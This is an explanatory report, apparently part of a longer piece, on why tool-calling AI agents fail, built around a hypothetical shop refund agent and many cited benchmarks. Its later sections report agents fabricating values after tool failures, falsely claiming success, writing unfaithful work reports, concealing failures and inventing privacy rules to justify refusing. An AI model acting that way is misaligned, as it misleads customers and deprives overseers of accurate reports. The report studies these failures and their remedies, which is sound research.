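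Other features of the test probably make the agents look better than they would with real customers. In 477 of the 507 tasks, an agent that leaves the records correct passes even if it tells the customer something false. The simulated customer stays cooperative and never changes its mind. The tasks aren't a representative sample of office work, so 66.5% isn't a reliable estimate of a deployed agent's success rate.

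The gap between occasional and repeated success also appears in *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step tasks that, like ThinkingBox, requires exact changes to the records. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 73.79% of single attempts. It passed 87.62% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 58.82% all three times. GPT-5.5 passed 82.97% at least once and 57.59% all three times. If every task had been equally hard for Kimi-K3, it would have passed about 40% of them all three times, so its failures were unevenly spread across tasks, as they were on ThinkingBox.

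On short, self-contained tasks the gap is much smaller. When Li, Ko and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 a set of 164 small programming exercises, five times each, it solved 97% at least once and 88% every time. The comparison is loose because 20 attempts give more chances to fail than five, but the exercises also involve no customer, policy or records that change along the way.

### Mistakes over many steps

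An agent has more chances to go wrong on a longer task. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and the steps are independent, the agent completes a ten-step task about 82% of the time (0.98^10) and a 50-step task about 36% of the time. To complete 99% of ten-step tasks, it would have to get 99.9% of its steps right.

For real agents, this calculation incorrectly assumes that a single wrong step always ruins the task and that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the next.

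Agents often recover from tool errors, for example by correcting an order number after a failed search. In ThinkingBox, Opus 5 made an average of 10.4 tool calls per attempt, of which 1.7 ended in an error. If every error had made the attempt fail and the errors had been independent, only about 16% of its attempts would have succeeded, but 66.5% did. Most of the failed attempts contain a tool error that the agent didn't recover from.

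The number of steps is also a poor guide to how hard a task is. ThinkingBox's hotel-booking tasks need 8.8 actions on average and its insurance tasks need 4.7, yet the 14 models in the main comparison averaged 40% on booking and 33% on insurance.

Mistakes also tend to cluster because later steps build on earlier ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures reliability with τ-bench partly because long conversations give errors more room to accumulate. The effect is clearest in programming. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) tested ten coding agents on 280 chains of 20 requests, with each request building on the work before it. The agents completed 95% of requests when given them individually and 51% when the requests were chained.

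Gupta attributes the failures to earlier mistakes that the agents had missed. The agents declared a request finished when their own tests passed, even if those tests missed a fault, and the next request then failed about twice as often. Gupta rules out poor code as the cause because later requests went nearly as well on checked agent code as on code written by people. When somebody outside the agent pointed out a failure and the agent had one chance to repair it, completion rose from 51% to 59%, and repaired mistakes no longer harmed later requests.

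The 82% estimate for the ten-step task may therefore be too high or too low, depending on how the shop measured the 98%. If it tested each step separately, starting from correct records, 82% may be too high, because some steps in a real run will start from an unnoticed mistake. If 98% is the average step success rate over complete runs, 82% is probably too low, because clustered mistakes leave more runs with none and the agent will recover in some of the others.

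## How does an agent come to call the wrong tool?

When the shop's agent cancels the tea tin instead of refunding the kettle, no part of the software malfunctions. The call is wrong only because it isn't what this customer wanted.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, describe the choice formally. Given a request, the model selects the tool t with the highest value of

P(t | request, name, description, schema)

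which is the probability of that tool given the request and the text about it, including the schema (the specification of its arguments). Because of sampling, the software sometimes picks a less likely tool instead. In either case, the choice is a prediction of which tool name comes next in a conversation like this one. Many models write out some reasoning before they choose, which can help, but the reasoning has only the same text to work from.

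In the kettle example, that text contains conflicting evidence. The customer's "cancel" matches the name cancel_order, and "give me my money back" fits that tool's description, because the tool repays whatever it cancels. The delivery date in the order record points to refund_order. A good model will usually give the delivery date more weight, but no component checks whether it did. A call to cancel_order passes the harness's checks, which confirm that a tool with that name exists and, in many systems, that the arguments match the schema.

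### Seven kinds of error

A tool call can go wrong in ways other than choosing the wrong tool. The table shows seven errors the shop's agent could make and how the software would respond.

| Error | In the shop | Response of the software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No call | The agent explains how refunds work and stops | None, because a message without a call is valid |
| Wrong tool | It calls cancel_order for the cracked kettle | Cancels the tea tin |
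| Invented tool | It calls refund_item, which doesn't exist | Returns an error |
| Right tool, wrong record | It refunds a kettle in order 4471, which belongs to someone else | Pays the refund |
| Wrong argument that fits the schema | It refunds €50, the total for the order, instead of €38 | Pays €50 |
| Wrong order | It refunds the kettle first and asks the customer to confirm afterwards | Pays the refund |
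| No recovery from an error | The customer mistypes the order number, find_order finds nothing, and the agent gives up | Returns "not found" |

A schema can require the amount to be a positive number, and €50 meets that requirement. To reject it, refund_order would need extra code that compares the amount with the price of the item. Catching the wrong record would also need extra code, to check who owns the order. Without these checks, the harness will reliably reject only one of the wrong calls in the table, the call to a tool that doesn't exist.

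*When Agents Fail to Act* (Huang, Malwe and Wang, 2026) counts errors of this kind in a system that reconciles invoices with a database. The researchers gave 14 models the same 1,980 test cases. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) completed 13.9% of them, while GPT-4.1 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 completed all of them. The researchers also read 200 failed runs by three of the weaker models. In about 68%, the model made no call where it needed one, and typically wrote a plausible sentence about the invoice instead. In the other 32%, it made a malformed call, for example to "database_query" when the tool's name was "db_query_tool".

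Stronger models made few errors of either kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 44 cases, and in 38 of them it passed wrong or invalid arguments to the tool that updates the database. All of these models are now old. The system also had only three tools with clearly different jobs, so the study is better evidence of whether models can make a correct call than of whether they can choose among similar tools.

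### What "80% tool-usage errors" means

ThinkingBox, Microsoft's test of office and customer-service work, provides more recent evidence. Li and colleagues used the messages, calls and results in each trace to sort each failed attempt by 14 models into one of four classes.

| Class | Average share of failures | Claude Opus 5 | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool usage | 79.9% | 96.4% | The agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or a failed lookup |
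| Wrong state update | 10.3% | 2.0% | A call changed the records, but the result was wrong |
| Incomplete resolution | 7.0% | 0.8% | The agent tried to act but left a question or a required confirmation open |
| No state-changing action | 2.9% | 0.8% | The agent found the information it needed but never made the change |

The 79.9% covers more than failures in which the agent chose the wrong tool. An agent that correctly calls find_order, gets no match and gives up also belongs in this class. So does one that picks the right refund tool, receives an error and carries on as if the refund had gone through. The tea tin case would probably count as a wrong state update, since cancel_order worked but changed the wrong item. Wrong selections can therefore fall into at least two of the classes, and the table doesn't give their total.

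The first class may also be too large. Agents often recover from tool errors, so an error in a failed attempt may not have caused the failure. Li and colleagues describe the classes as observable signs rather than unique causes.

A problem's share of failures also doesn't show how often it happens. Wrong state updates make up 27.8% of the failures of o3-pro, an older OpenAI model. Since o3-pro fails about 81% of its attempts, wrong state updates occur in roughly 22% of all its attempts. For Opus 5, which fails about a third of its attempts, the figure is 0.7%. Tool-usage errors make up a high share of Opus 5's failures partly because it makes few mistakes of the other kinds.

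The most useful lesson for the shop is probably to test what the agent does after a tool returns an error or finds nothing, because tests in which every lookup succeeds would miss the largest class of failures.

### From five tools to hundreds

The shop's five tools are fairly easy to tell apart. Suppose the shop connects its agent to the payment provider and the warehouse through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The payment provider's server adds void_payment, reverse_charge and issue_credit, and the warehouse's adds return_item and cancel_shipment. When a customer wants money back for a kettle, several tools now look suitable, and some would move money in ways the shop's policy doesn't allow.

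Nobody wrote these tool descriptions with the others in mind. Anyone can publish an MCP server, and the standard leaves the wording of descriptions largely open. Wang and colleagues examined 10,831 servers and found repeated tool names in 73% of them. In 3,449 servers, about a third, the description gave a wrong meaning for an argument, and in 3,093 it left out what a tool returns. The researchers think developers tend to write the code first and the description last.

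To test whether this matters, the researchers altered descriptions and measured how often models selected the tools. How well the text explained a tool's purpose had the largest effect (11.6%), followed by the text's accuracy (8.8%). They also had models choose among servers that do the same job. Models chose the server whose description met the researchers' standard 72% of the time, compared with 20% under an even split. Since the servers were equivalent, the wording alone made the difference. Models would presumably also favour a tool that works badly if its description were excellent.

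Amazon has had similar trouble with its shopping assistant. The agent needs hundreds and sometimes thousands of tools, many built from older internal software, according to *Evaluating AI agents*, a February 2026 post from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Poorly defined schemas and imprecise descriptions lead the agent to select the wrong tools. The irrelevant calls then fill up its context, slow it down and raise its costs.

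Amazon now has company-wide standards for how teams define a tool's arguments, outputs and description, and it uses language models to write much of this text. Teams test the result with a fixed set of requests that language models generated from logs of past calls. They measure separately whether the agent picks the right tool, fills in the right arguments and makes its calls in the right order. AWS doesn't report how often the assistant chose a wrong tool before or after these changes, so the post is stronger evidence of the problem than of the standards' success in solving it.

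The post also describes mistakes in identifying what a customer wants. Amazon's customer-service agent does this first, then hands the conversation to a specialised tool or agent. If it mistakes a refund request for a cancellation, the specialist may have no suitable tool.

A developer could improve the description of cancel_order simply by adding, "Don't use this for delivered items, even if the customer says 'cancel'. Use refund_order." Anthropic similarly advises developers to draw clear boundaries between tools, partly through consistent naming. Sample calls can help with arguments, because a schema may specify that a date is text without showing which format the shop uses. Adding them raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%, according to Public Notes, a developer's summary of an Anthropic release.

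### Does a long list make the model choose worse?

A large catalogue also takes up space in the model's context, the text it receives at each step. According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, tool definitions and results can use more than 50,000 tokens before the agent reads a request. Anthropic warns in its documentation that models select tools less accurately when developers load more than 30 to 50 at once. The agents in ThinkingBox have between 27 and 38 tools, depending on the organisation, so we can infer little from their results about agents with hundreds of tools.

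The most direct experiment is in *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents on ordinary desktop software. At each step, the agent can either click and type like a person or call a tool. A filter normally shows it only the tools for the application it is using. When the researchers removed the filter and showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%.

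The loss came from tasks where a tool would have helped. On those, the share the agent completed with tools fell from 20.4% to 12.4%, while the share it completed without them rose slightly, from 4.5% to 5.6%. Jia and colleagues conclude that the long list made the model less likely to use tools. Calls to the wrong tools could explain some of the drop, but at least part of it seems to have happened because the agent didn't call a tool when it should have.

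They also found that shuffling the list of descriptions, which had been in alphabetical order, raised the success rate from 20.5% to 22.7%. The whole gain, about nine extra successes, came from the 111 tasks where no tool would have saved any steps, and it could easily be chance.

Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) describe a related effect, "tool overload", in *Beyond Static Tools*. They gave three older models scientific problems and a library of 100, 250 or 500 small calculation tools. They tested each model on four subjects with two ways of searching the library, and accuracy was lower with 500 tools than with 100 in 18 of the 24 comparisons. Most of the differences were small, but when one small Qwen model used the original question as its search query, its accuracy on materials science fell from 35.8% to 24.0%, below the 30.1% it scored with no tools.

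A search step gave the models only the three best matches from the library for each part of a problem, so a crowded context can't be the main explanation here. A larger library has more tools that resemble the right one and can push it out of the top three. For example, a gas-law calculator that expects slightly different inputs may look like a perfect match.

*The 99% Success Paradox* makes a broader claim about long lists, but its evidence for tools is weaker. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, measure how selective a search is by comparing it with random picking:

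selectivity = log₂(P_observed / P_random)

Here P_observed is how often the search results contain at least one relevant item, and P_random is how often a random selection of the same size would. A score of 1 means the search succeeds twice as often as chance, and 0 means it does no better than chance. If four of 58 tools suit the task, a random five will include at least one of them about 31% of the time, so a perfect search that returns five tools scores about 1.7. If the system shows all 58, a random selection also always succeeds, so the score is 0.

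The paper reports that a language model answered less accurately at low selectivity, though the test used documents rather than tools. The model answered multiple-choice questions about messages from 20 online discussion groups, using either 10 or 100 retrieved messages. With 100 messages instead of 10, accuracy fell from 66% to 50% with one search method and from 68% to 58% with another. Each percentage is based on 50 questions, so the drops amount to eight and five questions.

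For tools, Repantis and colleagues only calculate the score and leave tests with real agents to future work. The calculation can't show that a model will choose badly from 58 tools. Any system that shows its whole catalogue scores 0, including the shop with five tools, where the agent may still choose well. The score measures how much the search step narrows the options before the model chooses.

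Together, the experiments make it likely that large tool catalogues lead to more wrong calls, but they don't establish how many tools are too many. Fifty tools with distinct jobs may well be easier to choose between than ten that all return money.

### Showing the model only a few tools

The usual remedy is to retrieve a few tools for each request instead of putting the whole catalogue in the context. In a common version, software converts each tool's description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts each request the same way, finds the tools with the most similar embeddings, and passes only those to the model.

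In Anthropic's version, the agent searches for tools itself. The model starts with a single search tool of about 500 tokens and typically loads three to five others as needed. In the company's example, this cuts the context used before work begins from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Anthropic also reports that accuracy on its internal tests with large tool libraries rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic sells the feature it tested, but the gains are large and consistent with the OSWorld-MCP result.

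Retrieval adds another way to fail, because the search can miss the right tool. Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*, tested a search over 121 tools with 140 requests. For 97.1% of the requests, the top three results contained at least one relevant tool. But each request had about three relevant tools on average, and the top three results contained only 59.6% of them.

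| Tools retrieved | Requests with at least one relevant tool | Share of all relevant tools found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85.0% | 31.5% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 97.1% | 72.5% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 90.6% |

The second column suits tasks that need a single tool, but the third matters more here because a refund needs find_order and refund_order, and sometimes escalate. A task may not require every relevant tool, so the shares don't translate directly into failed tasks, and the study doesn't report how many tasks an agent completed. One of its figures looks wrong. When the search returns a single tool, the share of results that are relevant should equal the share of requests with a relevant result, but the paper gives 92.1% for one and 85.0% for the other.

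The search did worst on file-handling tools, where its top three results included 49.3% of the relevant tools. Mudunuri and colleagues attribute this to similar operations such as read_file, write_file and copy_file. Similar tools are therefore hard for both the search and the model to tell apart, so tools still need clear descriptions when an agent uses retrieval.

Suppose the shop has 300 tools and shows the agent three at a time. The customer with the cracked kettle asks to "cancel" it and get the money back. The search ranks cancel_order, cancel_shipment and void_payment in the top three and refund_order fourth. Even a perfect model can't select refund_order because it isn't shown, and cancel_order may look like the best option left. In the trace, this looks the same as a bad choice by the model, so an engineer needs a record of which tools the model could see at that step to tell the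 two apart.

An agent may also need a tool that only becomes relevant after the search. If the broken item turns out to have cost €140, the policy requires the agent to escalate, but a search based on the customer's first message would not have found the escalation tool. An agent that can search again during the run may find it if the model identifies the need for another tool. The shop could avoid most of these problems by always showing the model the five original tools and searching only for the rest.

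### How stray calls accumulate

The same agent sometimes chooses well and sometimes badly on the same task, which crowded catalogues and poor descriptions don't explain. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for differences between such runs using data from Toolathlon, a test with 604 tools in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. In 515 combinations of a model and a task, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. Comparing runs within each combination rules out the model's ability and the task's difficulty as explanations for the different results.

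For each task, Lee defined a "canonical" set of tools as those that more than half of the successful runs used. To avoid circularity, Lee left out runs by a given model and its relatives when building the set for that model. A run's score is the number of tools it shares with the set, divided by the number that appear in either. If the set for a kettle refund is find_order and refund_order, a run scores 1 if it uses exactly those two tools and 2/3 if it also calls cancel_order.

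Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task. Lee estimates that a difference of that size goes with a chance of success 5.3 percentage points higher. The pattern is modest, and in about 40% of the combinations of model and task, the successful runs were no closer to the canonical set than the failed ones.

Lee also checked when successful and failed runs diverged. Halfway through, there was no statistically clear difference between them. A small difference appeared three quarters of the way through, and it was largest at the end. Calls outside the canonical set also tended to follow each other. They made up 18.1% of calls at baseline, and one such call raised the chance of another immediately after it by 22.7 percentage points. One plausible reason is that each result feeds into the next choice, but Lee leaves the explanation to later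 work.

This differs from the earlier kettle example, in which a single badly worded question decided the rest of the run. Lee's results suggest that gradual drift is more common than a single mistake at the start, at least in tasks with about 20 rounds of tool calls. But the score uses only the names of the tools, so a run that looks up the wrong customer at the first step and then calls all the right tools would score 1. The study therefore can't rule out early mistakes in the arguments.

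Lee argues that straying from the usual tools causes failure, but it could also be a symptom of failure. If refund_order returns an error, the agent may try void_payment and issue_credit because the task is already going badly. That would explain equally well why the difference appears late. Lee acknowledges that something else about a run could affect both the choice of tools and the outcome, and suggests settling the question by copying a run at the three-quarter mark, steering one copy back towards the usual tools, and leaving the other alone.

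Even if Lee is right about the cause, drift of this kind accounts for a minority of the failures in Toolathlon. The mixed combinations contain 782 failed runs, about 15% of the total, while the combinations in which a model failed all three attempts contain 4,455. Some of those models would have succeeded on a fourth or fifth attempt, so the true share of inconsistent failures is higher, but many of the tasks were probably too hard for the models of the time.

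Lee proposes a monitor that scores each run three quarters of the way through and restarts the worst third. Lee estimates this would raise the success rate of the restarted runs from 44.9% to 53.7%, but nobody has tried the monitor. The estimate relies on restarted runs staying as close to the usual tools as successful runs do, which seems optimistic. An ordinary restart is another attempt, and attempts at these mixed tasks succeeded about 49% of the time, so roughly half the predicted gain seems more realistic.

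Restarting would also be less useful in the shop, where an agent three quarters of the way through a conversation may already have cancelled the tea tin. The monitor would have to step in before the first call that changes a record, and by Lee's measurements, failing runs may not yet look different from successful ones at that point.

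## Why does an agent report wrong data with confidence?

An agent can choose the right tools and still misinform the customer. The shop's agent promised the kettle refund for Thursday although no tool had returned a date. The model generates likely text, and a day of the week is a likely answer to a question about when the money will arrive, whether or not a tool supplied one. An invented date reads exactly like a real one, and nothing in the harness checks the agent's message against the tool results.

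In other cases the value is real, but the agent misreads it or it is out of date. Suppose find_order shows the tea tin in the warehouse, but the tin leaves on a van during the hour the customer takes to reply. The agent might then say it can still cancel the tin. An agent can also report unfinished work as done, for example by announcing a refund after refund_order returned an error.

### When the tool returns nothing usable

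*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents invent values when given a tool that never works. It uses 1,024 questions about 16 fictional company systems, such as banking, orders, stock and medical results. Each system is combined with eight kinds of tool failure, with eight questions for each combination. Every question asks for one exact value, such as an account balance. The accounts, patients and products are invented, so the model can't know the value from its training and can get it only from the tool.

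The harness forces the model to call the tool on its first turn, allows more calls on the next two, and then blocks them. Every call returns the same unusable result, so trying again doesn't help. One such result, for an account balance, looks like this:

`{"status":"ok","data":{"value":#Zx!!}}`

The status indicates success, but the balance is unreadable. The researchers sort the possible responses into four classes:

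| Class | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Honest report | The account service returned an unreadable value, so I can't tell you the balance. |
| Unfaithful refusal | I am not able to access account balances. |
| Hedged answer | The balance appears to be #Zx!!, but this may be corrupted. |
| Fabrication | The current balance is $4,182.30. |

The refusal is false because the tool is for looking up balances. Sethi and colleagues use "dishonest" for any response that misrepresents what happened, including fabrications and unfaithful refusals. The word doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive anyone.

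In the main experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with a short prompt, of the kind a company might use, instructing it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. On 688 of the 1,024 questions, it responded dishonestly 14.10% of the time, and nearly all of these responses were fabrications. The rate excludes the other 336 questions because they were outside the tool's stated purpose, so a refusal could be true.

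Only one of 5,111 responses was hedged, so when the model gave a value, it almost always did so without a warning.

The fabrications include responses that repeat the broken value, such as "The current balance is #Zx!!", which a customer would notice. The rate of convincing wrong answers is therefore probably lower than 14.10%.

### Errors that look like answers

The kind of failure made an enormous difference:

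| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
| --- | --- |
| Status "error", server fault | 0.0% |
| Status "error", timeout | 0.0% |
| Status "ok", "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |
| Status "ok", unreadable value | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", required field missing | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", empty result | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", result cut off before the value | 3.5% |

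Sethi and colleagues call an error signalled if the result declares it, and unsignalled if the result's status looks like success. In 172 questions with a signalled error, the model never responded dishonestly. When the error was unsignalled, the model had to work out from the contents that something was wrong, and it often didn't. Redacted and unreadable values may be the worst because something already fills the answer's place.

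The overall 14.10% depends on the mix of failures that the researchers chose. Six of the eight kinds are unsignalled, and those six average 18.8%. The rate should be much lower in a system whose tools report most of their faults, and could be higher if the tools return "ok" whatever happens.

Empty results are a harder case because they can be correct. If find_order returns an empty list, the customer may have no orders, or the search may have failed. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, gave four older models from the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families 12 business tools that returned empty, incomplete or malformed data along with the web's standard success code. In 56.6% of 396 valid responses, the agent treated the broken result as a real one. For example, an agent that received a null value for a user's profile replied that no profile data was available.

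That reply is much milder than an invented bank balance, and the broad definition is probably one reason Singh's rate is so high. The reply could still do harm. If the shop's database is down and the agent tells a customer that order 4417 doesn't exist, the customer may well give up on the refund.

Singh also found agents inventing reasons for a failure. When the prompt told them to put privacy and data security first, false appeals to policy rose from 1 of 396 responses to 15 of 380. Nine of the 15 involved medical records. One agent said privacy rules prevented it from providing a patient's allergies, although no such rule existed and the lookup had returned nothing usable. The shop's engineers could easily miss a fault like this, because in the log the agent would appear to be following policy.

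Developers can remove the ambiguity by having a tool return different results for "no orders found" and "search failed". Sethi and colleagues expect that explicitly signalling tool errors would reduce dishonest responses without any change to the model, but they haven't tested this.

### One added instruction

Changing the prompt also helps. Sethi and colleagues read the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks, the ready-made harnesses that developers build on, and found that none includes instructions for when a tool fails. They tested three of these prompts and got dishonest responses in 12.06% to 24.67% of cases. The highest rate came from CrewAI, whose prompt has the strongest demand for a final answer. The comparison is rough, however, because they used a simpler test procedure for CrewAI and one of the other two frameworks.

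The researchers then added an instruction to their prompt. Before answering, the model had to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, choosing FAILED if the tool hadn't returned a usable value. They describe the instruction as a single sentence, but it is a short paragraph with examples of unusable results. Dishonest responses fell from 97 of 688 (14.10%) to six (0.87%). The model did better on 92 questions and worse on one.

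Telling the model to check the result, without giving it a status to report, left the rate at 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. The original prompt contains only an instruction to answer from the tool's value, with no alternative for when the value is missing. Their comparison supports this conclusion, but the status line also makes the model assess the result before writing anything else, which might help by itself.

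The same instruction worked less well in the frameworks' prompts. It cut the rate from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI (measured on half the systems), from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents.

The 0.87% applies only to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now an old model. In three other models, replacing a neutral prompt with the one that tells the model to rely on the tool's value increased fabrication. It rose by 17.49 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 15.33 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 6.24 for the larger gpt-oss-120b. An instruction to verify the result reduced fabrication in all three, though the reduction in one of them could be due to chance. The smaller models fabricated more often overall.

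Every tool call in the benchmark also fails, so a model that always wrote FAILED would get a perfect score. The experiment can't measure how often the status line would make an agent reject a good result, which the shop would need to know before using the status line. Another Gemini model classified the responses, and a person checked only 30 of its classifications.

### When the customer insists on an answer

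Signalled errors caused no dishonest responses in that experiment, but its questions put no pressure on the model. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds pressure in most of its 100 tasks. In every task a tool has visibly failed, for example because an attachment is missing, a program has crashed or the agent lacks permission. The user makes a neutral request in a fifth of the tasks. In the rest, the user expects a particular answer, is in a hurry, demands a choice, or asks the agent to conceal the failure.

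Six models responded to each task under three sets of instructions, and people rated all 3,600 responses:

| Instructions to the model | False success | Invented details | Useful response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose what failed and claim nothing unsupported | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation, next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

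Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, two fairly recent models, falsely reported success in 34.0% and 25.0% of their responses under the basic instructions. With the four fields, the rates fell to 0.0% and 2.0%.

Pressure from the user explains most of the difference from the 0.0% that Sethi and colleagues found. In the first three models that Zhu and colleagues tested, false success was close to zero when the user was neutral, in a hurry or expecting a particular answer, but reached 85.0% when the user demanded a choice. These models averaged 28.5% across five equally common kinds of request, so the rate must have been around 55% for the fifth kind, in which the user asked the agent to conceal the failure.

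In the shop, a customer might write, "Just yes or no, did my refund go through?" after refund_order has timed out. The agent couldn't find out, but the customer has asked for only a yes or no. A request to conceal a failure is different because the user already knows about the failure and the agent is following an instruction, though a bad one. The 22.8% therefore overstates how often an ordinary customer would be misled.

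Like the previous experiment, this one has no working tools, so it can't show whether agents give unnecessary warnings. The requests differ in content as well as pressure, and Zhu and colleagues don't report a second person's ratings.

### Real data, wrong answer

Clear error messages won't help when a tool works but the agent misunderstands the result. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 traces by hand, 30 for each of three models on each of ten tasks involving files and databases. Many of the failures came from assumptions that sounded reasonable but were wrong.

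One task asked how many orders exceeded a certain amount, and in some runs the model compared that amount with the order number. The shop's agent would make the same mistake if it were asked for orders over €100 and counted order 4417 because 4417 is more than 100. In other runs, the model guessed that a region's code was "SW" without looking at the codes in the database. The query found no matches, and the model reported a total of 0 without checking it.

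When a company in the question wasn't in the database, DeepSeek V3.1 sometimes reported the figures of a company with a similar name. It often mentioned the substitution in its reasoning, but someone who saw only the numbers couldn't tell. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes related behaviour in tasks with broken tools or mismatched sources, where agents concealed a failure and did something the user hadn't requested.

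Another model, IBM's Granite 4 Small, often read a data file and estimated the total, even though it could have run code to add up the rows. In one case it wrote 305,460 when the correct figure was 920,968.

An engineer can detect an invented delivery date by checking the trace to see whether any tool returned it. If the agent reports the wrong company's sales, that check passes because the database did return the number, so the engineer has to compare the query with the original question.

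Roig tested a simple remedy for the missing companies by adding a hint to the prompt, which told DeepSeek V3.1 to look at the database's structure first and to answer 0 if a company wasn't there. Its success rate rose from 52.9% to 87.5%, averaged over eight rounds of 30 runs. Most of the remaining failures involved missing order statuses, which the hint didn't mention. This kind of hint works well for problems the developer has thought of. Roig could write a good one because the test was designed to contain missing companies, but the shop's developers would first have to discover such problems in their own data.

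### Claims that the work is done

False successes are easier to count because the records show whether the task is complete. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined two large sets of existing test runs for false successes.

The first set comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate apps for email, payments, music and shopping. At the end of a task, the agent can write "success" or "fail" into a database, and separate tests check whether the apps' records are right. Advani found 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had recorded a status. In 1,425 of them (75.8%), it had written "success".

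The 75.8% is a share of only some of the failures. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they always write "success" when they finish, so their status contains no information. Runs that stopped without writing a status are also missing. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, all very old by current standards. The result is good evidence that an agent's own status can be nearly useless, but it is not a good estimate of the rate for today's agents.

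The second set, which is closer to the shop, consists of 9,876 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with eight newer models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agent claimed success in 616 of the 1,730 failed conversations. These false successes made up 6.2% of all conversations. In the simulated shop, they made up nearly half of the failures and about a tenth of all conversations. For example, an agent would tell a customer that it had submitted a return when no return existed.

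False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 but 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that writes out long reasoning before it responds. Advani read that reasoning and found that it tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had.

False successes made up only 3% of failures in the benchmark's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state of the phone or account independently. The shop customer with the broken kettle can't check the payments table. A customer who can see that nothing has changed may well stop the agent from closing the conversation, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one group of tasks works this way.

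### What coding agents report about their work

An agent can also describe a finished job inaccurately. Programmers who use coding agents often read only a short report at the end. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such reports from real sessions with records of what the agents had done. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim about the agent's own work, and 100 of those contained more than one.

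Of 339 other claims that agents corrected or admitted were wrong after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated success. Most of the rest misreported an observation, credited a result to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation.

Many of these claims were based on some real work. One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the change the user wanted was still missing. Another reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it applied to the previous version, and the new one hadn't started. A third added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14.

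Evidence like this makes the reports hard to doubt, because a passed test appears to support the whole claim. Readers can only tell that it doesn't if they know exactly what the test checked.

Correcting the claims also takes work. After challenging a claim, the user sent an average of 4.3 more messages, and the agent spent an average of 12.7 minutes responding and running tools. The median was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raise the average. Some of that time went into finishing the task itself.

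The 37.24% is best read as a description of these 435 reports, which come from public projects whose developers had agreed to have their sessions logged. A claim counts as unfaithful if the records don't support it, even if it is true. A report with one slightly overstated sentence therefore counts the same as a report of a deployment that never happened.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, found that problems that users had to correct became less common over time, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. That share may have grown only because other problems declined faster. Yang and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to inaccurate reports, since it's easier to reward a model for working code and a report of completion than for an accurate account of what it did.

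### Why model judges believe the claim

Companies often use a second language model to judge whether an agent did its job. If the same claims that mislead the customer also mislead that model, tasks the agent falsely reported as done will pass the check.

Advani gave five models a sample of the customer-service conversations and asked them whether the agent had completed the task. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect judgement would score 1. Across five prompts, no model scored above 0.65, and GPT-4o's best score was 0.545.

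The judges were apparently relying on how the conversation ended. They rated conversations with phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" as much more likely to be complete, whatever the records contained. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 0.576 to 0.640 when Advani removed the agent's last message. Giving it the full task specification as well as the conversation didn't raise the score above 0.640, so a lack of information doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

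When agents hadn't done the work, the judges also consistently rated those that admitted it as clearer failures than those that falsely claimed success. If the shop used these ratings to choose between two agents, it could end up with the one that misleads its customers.

Advani got better results from a much simpler program, a classifier trained on the words and word pairs in false and real successes. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But it was wrong about half of the conversations it flagged, and its performance fell sharply when Advani trained it on airline conversations and used it on the shop's, or vice versa.

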